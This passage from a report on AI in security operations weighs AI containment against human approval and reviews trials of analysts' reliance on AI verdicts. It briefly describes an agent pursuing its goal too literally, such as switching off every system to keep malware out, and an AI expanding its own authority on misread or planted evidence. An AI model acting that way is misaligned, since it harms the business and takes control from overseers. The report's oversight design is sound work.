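Suppose an AI is right in 90% of its requests to isolate a machine, and the analyst approves 95% of the right ones. The delay costs $5,000, an attack that runs on costs $200,000, and a review costs $50. Real threats then contribute 0.9 × (0.95 × 5,000 + 0.05 × 200,000), or $13,275, to the cost of waiting. The rest depends on C and e:

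| Cost of a wrong action (C) | Wrong actions approved (e) | Acting at once | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20% | $2,000 | $13,725 | Act at once |
| $400,000 | 20% | $40,000 | $21,325 | Wait |
| $400,000 | 70% | $40,000 | $41,325 | Act at once |

With e at 20%, waiting becomes the better choice once a wrong action costs more than about $167,000. Under the threshold rule alone, the AI would act in every row, because 90% is well above even the 67% required when C is $400,000.

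In the last row, the analyst approves so many wrong actions that her review prevents less loss than the delay causes. Abolishing the review would save $1,325 per request, but getting e back down to 20% would save $20,000. The SOC can find out which row applies by planting wrong requests, as in a reliance drill.

Delay accounts for $4,275 of the $13,275, and the other $9,000 comes from the analyst refusing one in 20 correct requests. On these figures, a SOC would gain more from showing her better evidence than from hurrying her.

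Delay matters more when no analyst is on shift. Suppose a ten-minute wait causes the $5,000 of damage and each further minute adds $500. In the second row, waiting remains the better choice for about 54 minutes. A company with an analyst on shift can therefore require approval, but one that has to wake someone, explain the incident and wait for them to connect may be better off letting the AI act at night. Real damage grows less evenly and can jump within seconds when ransomware starts encrypting, so the team should set a limit on waiting that expires before then.

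The calculation assumes that immediate action averts all of the loss. Often it won't, because the intruder has already copied files or has a second way in. Suppose isolation, whether immediate or approved, works only half the time, and otherwise the full $200,000 is lost. The advantage of acting quickly is then halved, and waiting becomes the better choice once C exceeds about $84,000 instead of $167,000. If the data has already been taken and the intruder has gone, the analyst loses nothing by waiting.

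### Automatic containment in use

Commercial products already stop some attacks from spreading without waiting for human approval. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of Defender XDR, is a well-documented example. *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) lists seven kinds of attack that could trigger it at the time. They include ransomware operated by a person, accounts taken over by password guessing, and business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a mailbox to commit financial fraud. The payroll intruder who forwarded the clerk's mail might well have triggered automatic disruption.

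When the product identifies such an attack, it can suspend the account or contain the device. According to Microsoft, containing a device blocks its communication in both directions. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, on the blog trackr.live, explains that the organisation's other machines enforce the block by blocking traffic to and from the suspect one. This works even if the suspect machine has no security software. A newer action, still in preview, makes the compromised machine isolate itself and keep only its connection to Microsoft's security service. This action covers only managed workstations used by staff, so it can't isolate a payment server.

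Critical machines need something narrower than a complete block. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes how Microsoft added containment that depends on a device's role in the network to protect critical systems. Like the partial block on the payment server, this kind of containment reduces C.

A customer can also exclude accounts and devices from automated response. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* gives sensitive accounts as an example, but Microsoft doesn't recommend exclusions because they weaken the protection. Wrongly locking the only administrator who can repair the payroll system would do serious harm, but that account would also be the most useful one for an intruder to steal. If a company excludes it, someone has to be on call to disable it by hand.

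Account exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by the customer's custom detection rules, so an excluded administrator can still lose access if a colleague has written such a rule. Anyone with the Security Administrator role can add an exclusion. An intruder who obtained that role could exempt the accounts they were using, so the SOC should treat each change to the exclusion list as an alert.

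An organisation can also lack automatic containment without knowing it. Each of Microsoft's automatic containment actions requires the relevant product, and its endpoint product must also be set to discover devices on the network before it will contain one automatically. A company with only part of the suite may therefore get an alert where it expected a lockout. The only reliable way to find out is to stage a harmless attack and see whether it is contained.

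After a disruption, Microsoft labels the incident with the type of attack and marks the suspended users and contained devices. Microsoft says an analyst can find each action in the product's history and choose "Undo". This restores access but not the hours of work that staff have lost, and how quickly it happens depends mostly on how soon someone reads the notification.

Darktrace's response product learns a device's usual pattern of connections and can block only the unusual ones, while normal work continues. Customers can let it act alone or have it wait for a person to confirm each action.

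These products operate at the conditional level of the five when they act without confirmation. The customer sets some of the limits, but the vendor writes the detections and so largely decides how much evidence is enough to act. To know p for its own network, a buyer will have to count its wrongful containments.

### A faulty update on 8.5 million machines

Limits on scope matter even for actions that look routine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its security software on customers' Windows machines. The machines that loaded it crashed, and many couldn't restart. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on.

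CrowdStrike's ordinary release process distributed the file after a fault in the checking software let it through, and no AI made the decision to send it. The outage shows what can happen when software with deep access to millions of machines receives the same wrong instruction within minutes, but it is not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The update was reversible in principle, but it had disabled the channel the company would have used to reverse it.

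An AI used to contain attacks can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it isolates a domain controller, administrators may be unable to log in to the console they need to undo the isolation. Before giving the AI that power, a team should test undoing the isolation from a machine that can't reach the domain controller, using an emergency account that doesn't depend on it. Microsoft's self-isolating workstations keep a connection open for a similar purpose.

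CrowdStrike had also sent the file to customers broadly without trying it on a small group first. Most updates can wait a few hours for such a trial, but containment often can't, since ransomware may be on 50 machines at once. An organisation can instead cap the number of machines the AI isolates on its own. The AI might isolate ten immediately and need a person's approval for the eleventh. That approval would have to come quickly in a real outbreak, but requiring it would stop a false alarm from taking the whole office offline.

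### Whether human approval is too slow

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual argument for letting machines act, which is that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval "at every step". The report, published jointly by CSET and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, draws on literature reviews and interviews with 23 experts. Identifying an attack quickly isn't enough to stop it. When Russia used a destructive program called HermeticWiper against Ukraine in February 2022, engineers analysed and named it within hours, but it was still disabling computers there at least a month later.

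The law firm Gilbert + Tobin states the report's finding more strongly, saying that defence loses its advantage as soon as any human approval is required. The difference matters to a SOC because an agent that investigates by itself and asks for approval once, before the lockout, avoids most of the delay that Lohn and colleagues describe.

They also give reasons for keeping people involved. Some actions, such as stopping a service or wiping a computer, are so risky that even human defenders rarely have full authority to take them. An agent might overreact to an imagined threat or pursue its goal too literally. For example, an agent whose only aim was to keep malware off every system could switch them all off. Attackers also aren't always faster than people, since copying large files takes time and some intruders move slowly to avoid detection.

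Lohn and colleagues found that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, but they were looking for agents that choose among many kinds of action across a whole network. Less than a year later, Partyka described automatic containment in use in a Microsoft product, which takes a few kinds of action in response to recognised attacks. The product shows that narrow automatic action is practical, but it is little evidence of whether a company should trust a general-purpose agent to defend its network.

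Peter Anstee of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Aussies grappling with AI's role in cyber threat decision making*, also doubted that cyber conflict had become too fast for humans to make decisions, but said his government was still "grappling with" the question. On the same panel, the legal scholar Shiri Krebs asked what a person in the loop can do when too many decisions arrive at once. Attacks have become more automated. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, date the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025 and consider the arrangements for trusting and governing defensive agents underdeveloped.

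An analyst can approve an action only after a tool has detected something, but published attack speeds are measured from when the attacker gets in. Both sides tend to talk as if approval started then too. Suppose an intruder needs 29 minutes to reach a second machine. If the alert comes after five minutes, a ten-minute review still leaves 14 minutes to spare. If it comes after 40, even an AI that acts instantly is too late to prevent that. Palo Alto Networks found that evidence was often in the logs during an attack, but teams had to piece it together from separate systems. For many companies, detecting attacks sooner would save more time than removing the approval step.

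The loss also depends on more than speed. In more than 90% of Palo Alto Networks' cases, faulty settings or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker. Help Net Security reports an incident in which Bromiley saw an intruder go from exploring the network to moving between machines within minutes. The team wished, among other things, that it had already restricted its service accounts (the accounts that programs use) so that the intruder couldn't get as far. Such restrictions reduce both B and D, which makes it safer to wait for a person.

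Human approval is too slow for a narrow action against a fast attack that the SOC has detected early, especially at night. The case for removing approval is much weaker when a wrong action could stop the whole company, or when an intruder has probably been inside for weeks. If the action affects a domain controller during a ransomware attack, neither waiting for a sleeping analyst nor letting an AI agent act without restrictions is a good option.

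### Approving the action in advance

Pre-authorisation lets people make the decision before an incident, when they have time to think. The SOC manager and the system's owner agree that if specified evidence appears, the AI may take a given action without asking. They also agree on the action's limits and how to undo it, as in a row of the Security Autonomy Matrix, and on whom to alert. A person has still approved this type of action, but nobody has judged whether it fits the particular incident. The trigger needs to be precise. "Suspicious activity on a server" would leave most of the judgement to the AI, while "two file servers are encrypting files under the same account" can be tested on past data.

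The most useful action to approve in advance is often a temporary one. Suppose the AI can hold a server's unusual connections for 15 minutes while an analyst investigates. The hold costs $2,000 in lost business whether or not the threat is real. It stops the damage while it lasts, so D falls to zero and the analyst has time for a proper review. If she approves 20% of wrong isolations, the average cost with C at $400,000 is 2,000 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 200,000 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 400,000 + 50, or $19,050. Isolating the server at once costs $40,000. Waiting for the analyst without a hold costs about the same if she is so rushed that she approves 70% of wrong isolations. Lohn and colleagues suggest that defenders might similarly slow down a whole network during an attack so that people can keep up.

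They also suggest that an agent's authority could vary with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON level does. On an ordinary day, a SOC might let its AI isolate only workstations. Once the incident manager declares a ransomware outbreak, the AI could also isolate file servers and cut the links between offices, because B is higher and a threat is much more likely to be real. Only a person should be able to declare the outbreak. Otherwise, the AI could expand its own powers because it misread the evidence or because an attacker fed it false evidence. The extra authority should also lapse after a few hours unless the manager renews it.

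For the domain controller, the team would have to plan a specific response as well as give the AI permission to act. A company with two controllers could let the AI isolate one if the other is healthy, and require approval before it isolates the second. A company with only one might let the AI block remote administration from ordinary workstations, which would hamper an intruder but still let staff log in. The team would need to rehearse either plan, because a forgotten program may depend on the connection the AI would cut.

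Someone also has to decide what happens if a hold runs out before the analyst answers. The AI could release the machine or keep it isolated, but either way the decision is made without her. For a clerk's laptop, keeping it isolated is usually better, because only one person loses work. For the payment server, the team might have the AI call a second person after five minutes and release the server after 15.

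## Whether better-calibrated trust improves incident outcomes

Planting errors in the AI's output and rechecking closed alerts takes up analysts' time, but is meant to make their trust in the AI more accurate and so make incidents fewer or less damaging. Serious incidents are too rare for a single SOC to observe this effect directly, so the case for these checks depends on studies of the steps between more accurate trust and better incident outcomes.

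Better-calibrated trust reduces losses only if analysts change which of the AI's verdicts they follow, the change makes more of their decisions right, those decisions stop intruders sooner, and stopping them sooner saves money. Any of these steps can fail. An analyst who learns that the AI is weak on payroll alerts may have no time to act on that knowledge, or she may reject a wrong "close" verdict at 03:30 and find nobody awake who can lock the account.

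| Link | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust improves reliance | Weak | Most of it comes from laboratories outside security |
| Better reliance improves decisions | Moderate | The best trial covers only phishing emails |
| Better decisions speed up the response | Weak | Field studies measure how fast incidents close, and wrong decisions can also close them fast |
| A faster response reduces losses | Moderate | Attack timings make it plausible, but cost surveys can't show how much it saves |

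Most of the research compares people who have AI with people who don't. Access to AI can improve results even if trust is badly calibrated, because a fairly accurate tool helps someone who follows it blindly. A study that finds a benefit from access therefore doesn't show that calibration matters.

### When the AI wrongly clears an email

The most informative trial comes from Microsoft, which sells the AI agent it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 analysts from outside the company each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One group worked without AI, and another saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email. The third received the emails in an order set by the agent, starting with those it judged malicious, but didn't know that an AI was involved.

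The agent made no mistakes on the emails Bono had collected, so he fabricated some mistakes. He changed the agent's verdict on genuine phishing emails to "not malicious" and attached to each a justification that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. Each queue contained one such email and one harmless email that the agent appeared to have labelled malicious.

Analysts missed the threat 46% of the time when they saw the AI agent wrongly clear a malicious email, compared with 17% for those working without AI. When the agent correctly cleared a harmless email, analysts who saw its verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 65% without AI. When it wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, about half of each group made the same mistake, so the agent's error had little effect on their judgement.

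These analysts should have had accurate beliefs about the agent. Bono told everyone who saw its verdicts that about 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct, which matched the 19 out of 20 in each queue. Knowing the average didn't help them find the one that was wrong. In Lee and See's terms, he had given them the information for calibration but not for resolution. A SOC that displays its AI's overall accuracy on a dashboard might get the same result, and would probably do better to show analysts which kinds of email the AI gets wrong.

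Whether these analysts relied on the agent too much depends on what each error costs. On the 20 emails that the agent cleared, they averaged about four fewer false alarms per person than the control group and about 0.29 more missed threats, or roughly 14 fewer false alarms for each extra missed threat. If a false alarm wastes $15 of an analyst's time, this saves money only if a missed phishing email costs less than about $200 on average. Many such emails do no harm because nobody acts on them, but one that captures a payroll clerk's password could cost far more.

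Bono instead sees little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with its clearances. Microsoft's product closes those emails without review. Analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and 83% of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails. But the 6.5 figure relies on the agent's perfect score on the original emails. It falls to about five with precision and recall of 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

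If employees reported 1,000 emails and 119 were malicious, the same share as in Bono's sample, the agent at that accuracy would close 881, including 24 malicious ones. On the trial's figures, analysts who reviewed all 881 and could see its verdicts would spend about 26 hours, catch 13 of the 24 and raise about 120 false alarms. Without the verdicts, they would spend about 35 hours, catch 20 and raise about 300 false alarms. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they are presumably minutes, because two seconds is implausibly fast.) Few SOCs would take on that much work to review every clearance, but they could still review cleared emails addressed to payroll staff and executives, with the verdicts hidden.

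### What analysts ask an AI to do

In a trial, analysts see a verdict whether or not they want one. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied what analysts ask for when they can choose, using 3,090 questions that 45 volunteers asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The volunteers worked at eSentire, a company that runs security operations for others. About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, typically what a command does, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

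Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to interpret evidence and make the decisions themselves. The log supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second, because GPT-4's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what a command was for. An analyst could base her decision on such an answer without asking for a verdict. The 4% may also be low because the model had no access to eSentire's systems and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it often lacked the information to judge an incident. Analysts may well ask for verdicts more often from an agent that has already read the logs.

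One analyst in the log seems to have stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others carried on for months after apparent errors. Either reaction could be sensible, depending on how often the model was right, but the researchers didn't measure its accuracy or how the investigations turned out. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that supported the study with eSentire, plans a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' own accounts. A newer paper, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), still reports a lack of evidence on how people and organisations shape the adoption of language-model companions in working SOCs.

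### Trials with and without AI

Microsoft ran its first trials of Security Copilot, a language-model assistant, between October 2023 and January 2024. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, gave Copilot to half of 147 security professionals and half of 149 novices. In a test environment, all of them investigated a ransomware attack and a mailbox takeover much like the payroll clerk's. The speeds recorded in the trials are now mainly of historical interest because the product and its models have changed.

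Professionals averaged 9.74 out of 15 on multiple-choice questions with Copilot and 9.07 without it. Novices averaged 9.67 with it and 7.15 without. After adjusting for the difference in accuracy, the researchers estimated that Copilot made both groups about a quarter faster overall.

In the task closest to containment, professionals were asked how to respond to the attack. Those with Copilot were about as accurate as those without it but took 26% longer, perhaps because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Copilot helped most with incident summaries, in which professionals using it included 6.95 of 15 key facts, compared with 4.67 for those without it. A language model graded the summaries but wasn't told to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with more key facts could have scored higher even if it also contained invented claims.

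Novices greatly overestimated how much time Copilot saved them, putting it at 38 minutes on average when the group without it took only about five minutes longer. Part of the gap is because many people in the group without Copilot gave up early. Even so, a SOC could easily be misled if it decides how far to rely on an AI by asking analysts how much time it saves.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) found that Copilot raised accuracy by about 35% and cut task time by about 30%. But the participants were troubleshooting sign-ins and devices, and sign-in problems are usually not caused by attacks.

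The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a more recent trial, which covered investigations of escalated alerts. The alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to investigate two alerts with or without Dropzone AI's agent. People with the agent finished 45% faster on an alert about access to cloud storage and 61% faster on one about failed logins.

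The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with AI and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the login alert. The advertised gain of "22–29%" is therefore in percentage points. Dropzone is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project, but the alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content.

The high scores suggest that the agent was right about both alerts. If it was, anyone who copied its answers would have scored well, and the benchmark can't be used to tell whether they would have caught a mistake.

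The alliance also measured how completely people investigated each alert. Completeness fell by 29% from the storage alert to the login alert among those working manually, and by 16% among those with AI. The alliance attributes the smaller drop to AI users being more resistant to fatigue, although the login alert may have been harder to investigate fully by hand.

Participants also rated their confidence in their findings. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that both groups averaged between 3.6 and 3.7 on a four-point scale and says this suggests that AI created no false assurance. But people working manually were wrong about a third of the time and were just as confident as the AI-assisted group, who were usually right, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The ratings also measured participants' confidence in their own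 conclusions, not their trust in the AI.

### Time to resolution in working SOCs

Customers' records can show whether such gains hold up in real operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, using data on 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024. The study compared how much resolution times changed in each group after adoption, so that a lasting difference between the groups wouldn't count as an effect of Copilot.

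In the third month after adoption, mean time to resolution was 30.13% lower than the comparison group's record would predict. The adopters had averaged 58 minutes before, so this is a reduction of about 17 minutes per incident. Incidents took 3% longer in the first month and 13% less time in the second, but chance could explain either change. The third month's result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.0487), and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half the resolution time.

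Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to learn to use the tool, which is plausible. Most of their alternative analyses also gave savings of around 30%. One, which removed the minimum incident time, gave 22.6%, but chance could explain that result.

This study measures time from when an analyst first opens the incident, so it leaves out the time an intruder spends undetected and the time an alert waits in the queue. The main analysis also excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours, which probably removes many of the worst. Yet Microsoft tells customers in a brochure that the 30% reduction brings a sustained improvement that "minimizes adversary dwell time". The study didn't measure dwell time, and one month's result is weak evidence that an improvement will last.

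Time to resolution can also fall because analysts are closing real threats as false alarms, which is quick. Suppose a SOC handles 100 incidents. Ninety are false alarms that take 30 minutes each, and ten are real attacks that take 310 minutes each, so the average is 58 minutes. If wrong advice from an AI leads analysts to close six of the ten attacks after 30 minutes, the average falls to about 41 minutes, an apparent improvement of 29%, even though six intruders remain in the network.

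A follow-up study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), included a rough check for this problem by measuring how often organisations reopened incidents they had closed. In the main analysis, which filtered out outliers, adopting Copilot was associated with a 68% fall in the likelihood of reopening. Without that filter, the fall was 19%, which could be due to chance. Even a reliable fall would be hard to interpret, because a team reopens an incident only when someone notices a mistake, and analysts who trust the AI's closures too much see less reason to look for one.

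Companies that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. Bono, Grana and Xu matched them on industry, country and the security products they owned, among other things, but acknowledge that matching can't remove every difference. For example, a company may buy Copilot because its security budget has grown, and also use that budget to hire analysts. Its incidents would then close faster even if nobody opened Copilot. Companies that expect the largest benefit are the most likely to buy, so the average company might gain less than the adopters did.

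### What breach costs can show

IBM and the Ponemon Institute measured the financial cost of breaches. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the average breach cost $4.99 million, and organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security paid $1.93 million less than those that used none. The sample was 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM, which sells security products and services, attributes the difference in cost to AI and automation.

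Better management could produce the same difference by itself. In an invented example, well-run companies lose $3.4 million per breach, an equal number of badly run companies lose $6.6 million, and AI doesn't change either figure. If 80% of the well-run companies use AI but only 20% of the badly run ones do, AI users lose an average of $4.04 million and the others $5.96 million. The gap is $1.92 million, almost exactly the figure IBM reports. AI may well account for some of the real gap, but the comparison can't show how much.

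Breach costs differ between countries. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the average American breach at $11.5 million, more than twice the global figure. If AI use also varies between countries, a simple comparison of breach costs for AI users and non-users will partly reflect differences between countries.

The law firm Alston & Bird reports another IBM finding, that extensive users identified and contained breaches about 65 days sooner than non-users. The average breach lasted 247 days from intrusion to containment. Saving 17 minutes after an analyst opens an incident can't explain a 65-day difference. Earlier detection could, and so could the better logs that well-run companies keep. IBM also groups AI with other automation, so the difference may be due as much to playbooks as to language models.

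A sample of breached organisations misses some of AI's successes, because an intrusion that AI stopped before any data was lost does not count as a breach. It also misses failures in which AI closed an alert on an intruder whom nobody has found yet. Cybersecurity Dive reports that half of organisations breached in 2025 are using AI agents to hunt for threats, but some may have bought them afterwards, because of the breach.

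IBM (2026) says one in four companies still haven't adopted AI and automation in their security operations. The $1.93 million figure is a reason for them to try these tools, but a poor estimate of what they would save. The figure also doesn't show whether companies that already use AI should trust it more or less, because the survey compares companies by how much they use AI, and a company can use it extensively but check it badly.

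Self-reports can support narrower claims. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert their team had ignored later became an incident. This is reasonable evidence that ignored alerts include real attacks, since people are likely to remember such an incident, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. At the load that Mohsin and colleagues cite, a team ignores about 3,000 alerts a day, or more than a million a year, so even a tiny share of real attacks would eventually lead to an incident.

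The 60% figure also doesn't show whether an AI would have recognised the alerts that mattered, since an AI can read an alert and wrongly close it. Some of the other 40% may have ignored an alert about a real attack without ever connecting the two.

### A trial of calibration itself

None of these studies improved one group's calibration and then compared its incidents with another's. What they measure is mostly access:

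| Study | Comparison | What it measures | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | With and without Copilot | Access | Microsoft |
| Bono | With and without the agent's verdicts | Access and reliance | Microsoft |
| Cloud Security Alliance | With and without Dropzone | Access | The alliance, with Dropzone's support |
| Bono and colleagues | Adopters and non-adopters of Copilot | Access | Microsoft |
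| Singh and colleagues | None | Some aspects of reliance | CSIRO and eSentire |
| IBM | Extensive use and no use | Access | IBM |

The phishing trial came closest. Everyone who saw the agent's verdicts also saw its accuracy figures, so a further group that saw only the verdicts would have made it a test of whether those figures help. A fuller trial could take place at a company that runs SOCs for many customers, where a large number of analysts use the same AI. It would have three arms:

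- analysts see the AI's verdicts alone
- analysts see the verdicts and the AI's overall accuracy
- analysts see the verdicts and its accuracy on each type of alert, and get prompt feedback on planted verdicts, both right and wrong

All three arms would have the same AI and similar staffing, so differences in access or budget couldn't explain the results. The company should assign whole teams at random, because analysts on the same shift would tell each other what they had learned. If the vendor updates the model during the trial, every arm should get the update on the same day.

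The researchers would first have to confirm that the training had changed the analysts' calibration. Each month, analysts could predict how many of the AI's next 20 verdicts on each type of alert would be right. If the predictions were no better in the third arm, the training would have failed, and any difference in later results would need another explanation. If the predictions improved but the analysts still followed the same wrong verdicts, better calibration would not have changed their decisions, which is the first step towards changing incident outcomes.

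The researchers would use planted verdicts to measure overreliance and underreliance, and staged attacks to measure the response. They would record whether the team contained each attack and how long containment took from the first access. Uncontained attacks should stay in the results as failures, because otherwise a team could improve its average time by missing the difficult ones.

The number of cases needed depends on how common the outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, each arm needs about

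n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If better calibration reduced missed threats after a wrong clearance from 46% to 30%, a trial would need about 140 independent cases in each arm to detect the difference. In Bono's trial, 56 analysts saw the verdicts and each had one wrong clearance, so adding a second group of the same size would still have provided too few cases. A trial could instead give each analyst ten planted errors over several months. It would need more than 140 cases in each arm, because decisions by the same analyst or team tend to be similar, but a large provider could run a trial of that size.

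Measuring the effect on real breaches would require a far larger trial. If 5% of organisations suffered a serious breach each year and better calibration reduced this to 4%, each arm would need about 6,700 organisations for a year. Preventing a fifth of serious breaches is also optimistic, since many have nothing to do with an AI verdict. Breach costs would be even harder to compare, because a single enormous breach could determine the result.

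A feasible trial would therefore be limited to staged attacks. The researchers could record how far each attack got and estimate the savings using the company's own figures for downtime and recovery. The savings would be partly calculated, but the trial would test the earlier steps directly. The result would be easier to believe if the sponsor didn't sell the AI and if the researchers published their choice of outcomes before the trial started.

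### Learning from real incidents

Organisations can also learn from their own incidents if they record what part the AI played. A useful incident report would include what the AI advised and when, which evidence it had retrieved, whether anyone checked the advice, and what happened next. If the report on the payroll login records only that the analyst closed the alert at 03:40, readers can't tell whether she accepted a wrong verdict without checking it or checked the staff calendar and found a holiday that the clerk had since cancelled. The difference matters because more careful checking would help in the first case, while the second calls for a more reliable calendar.

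The SOC needs the same details for incidents that ended well. If analysts followed an unchecked AI verdict in 70% of the intrusions they missed and 70% of those they caught, the lack of checking doesn't explain why they missed some and caught others. Looking only at the missed intrusions would make the AI look responsible for most of them.
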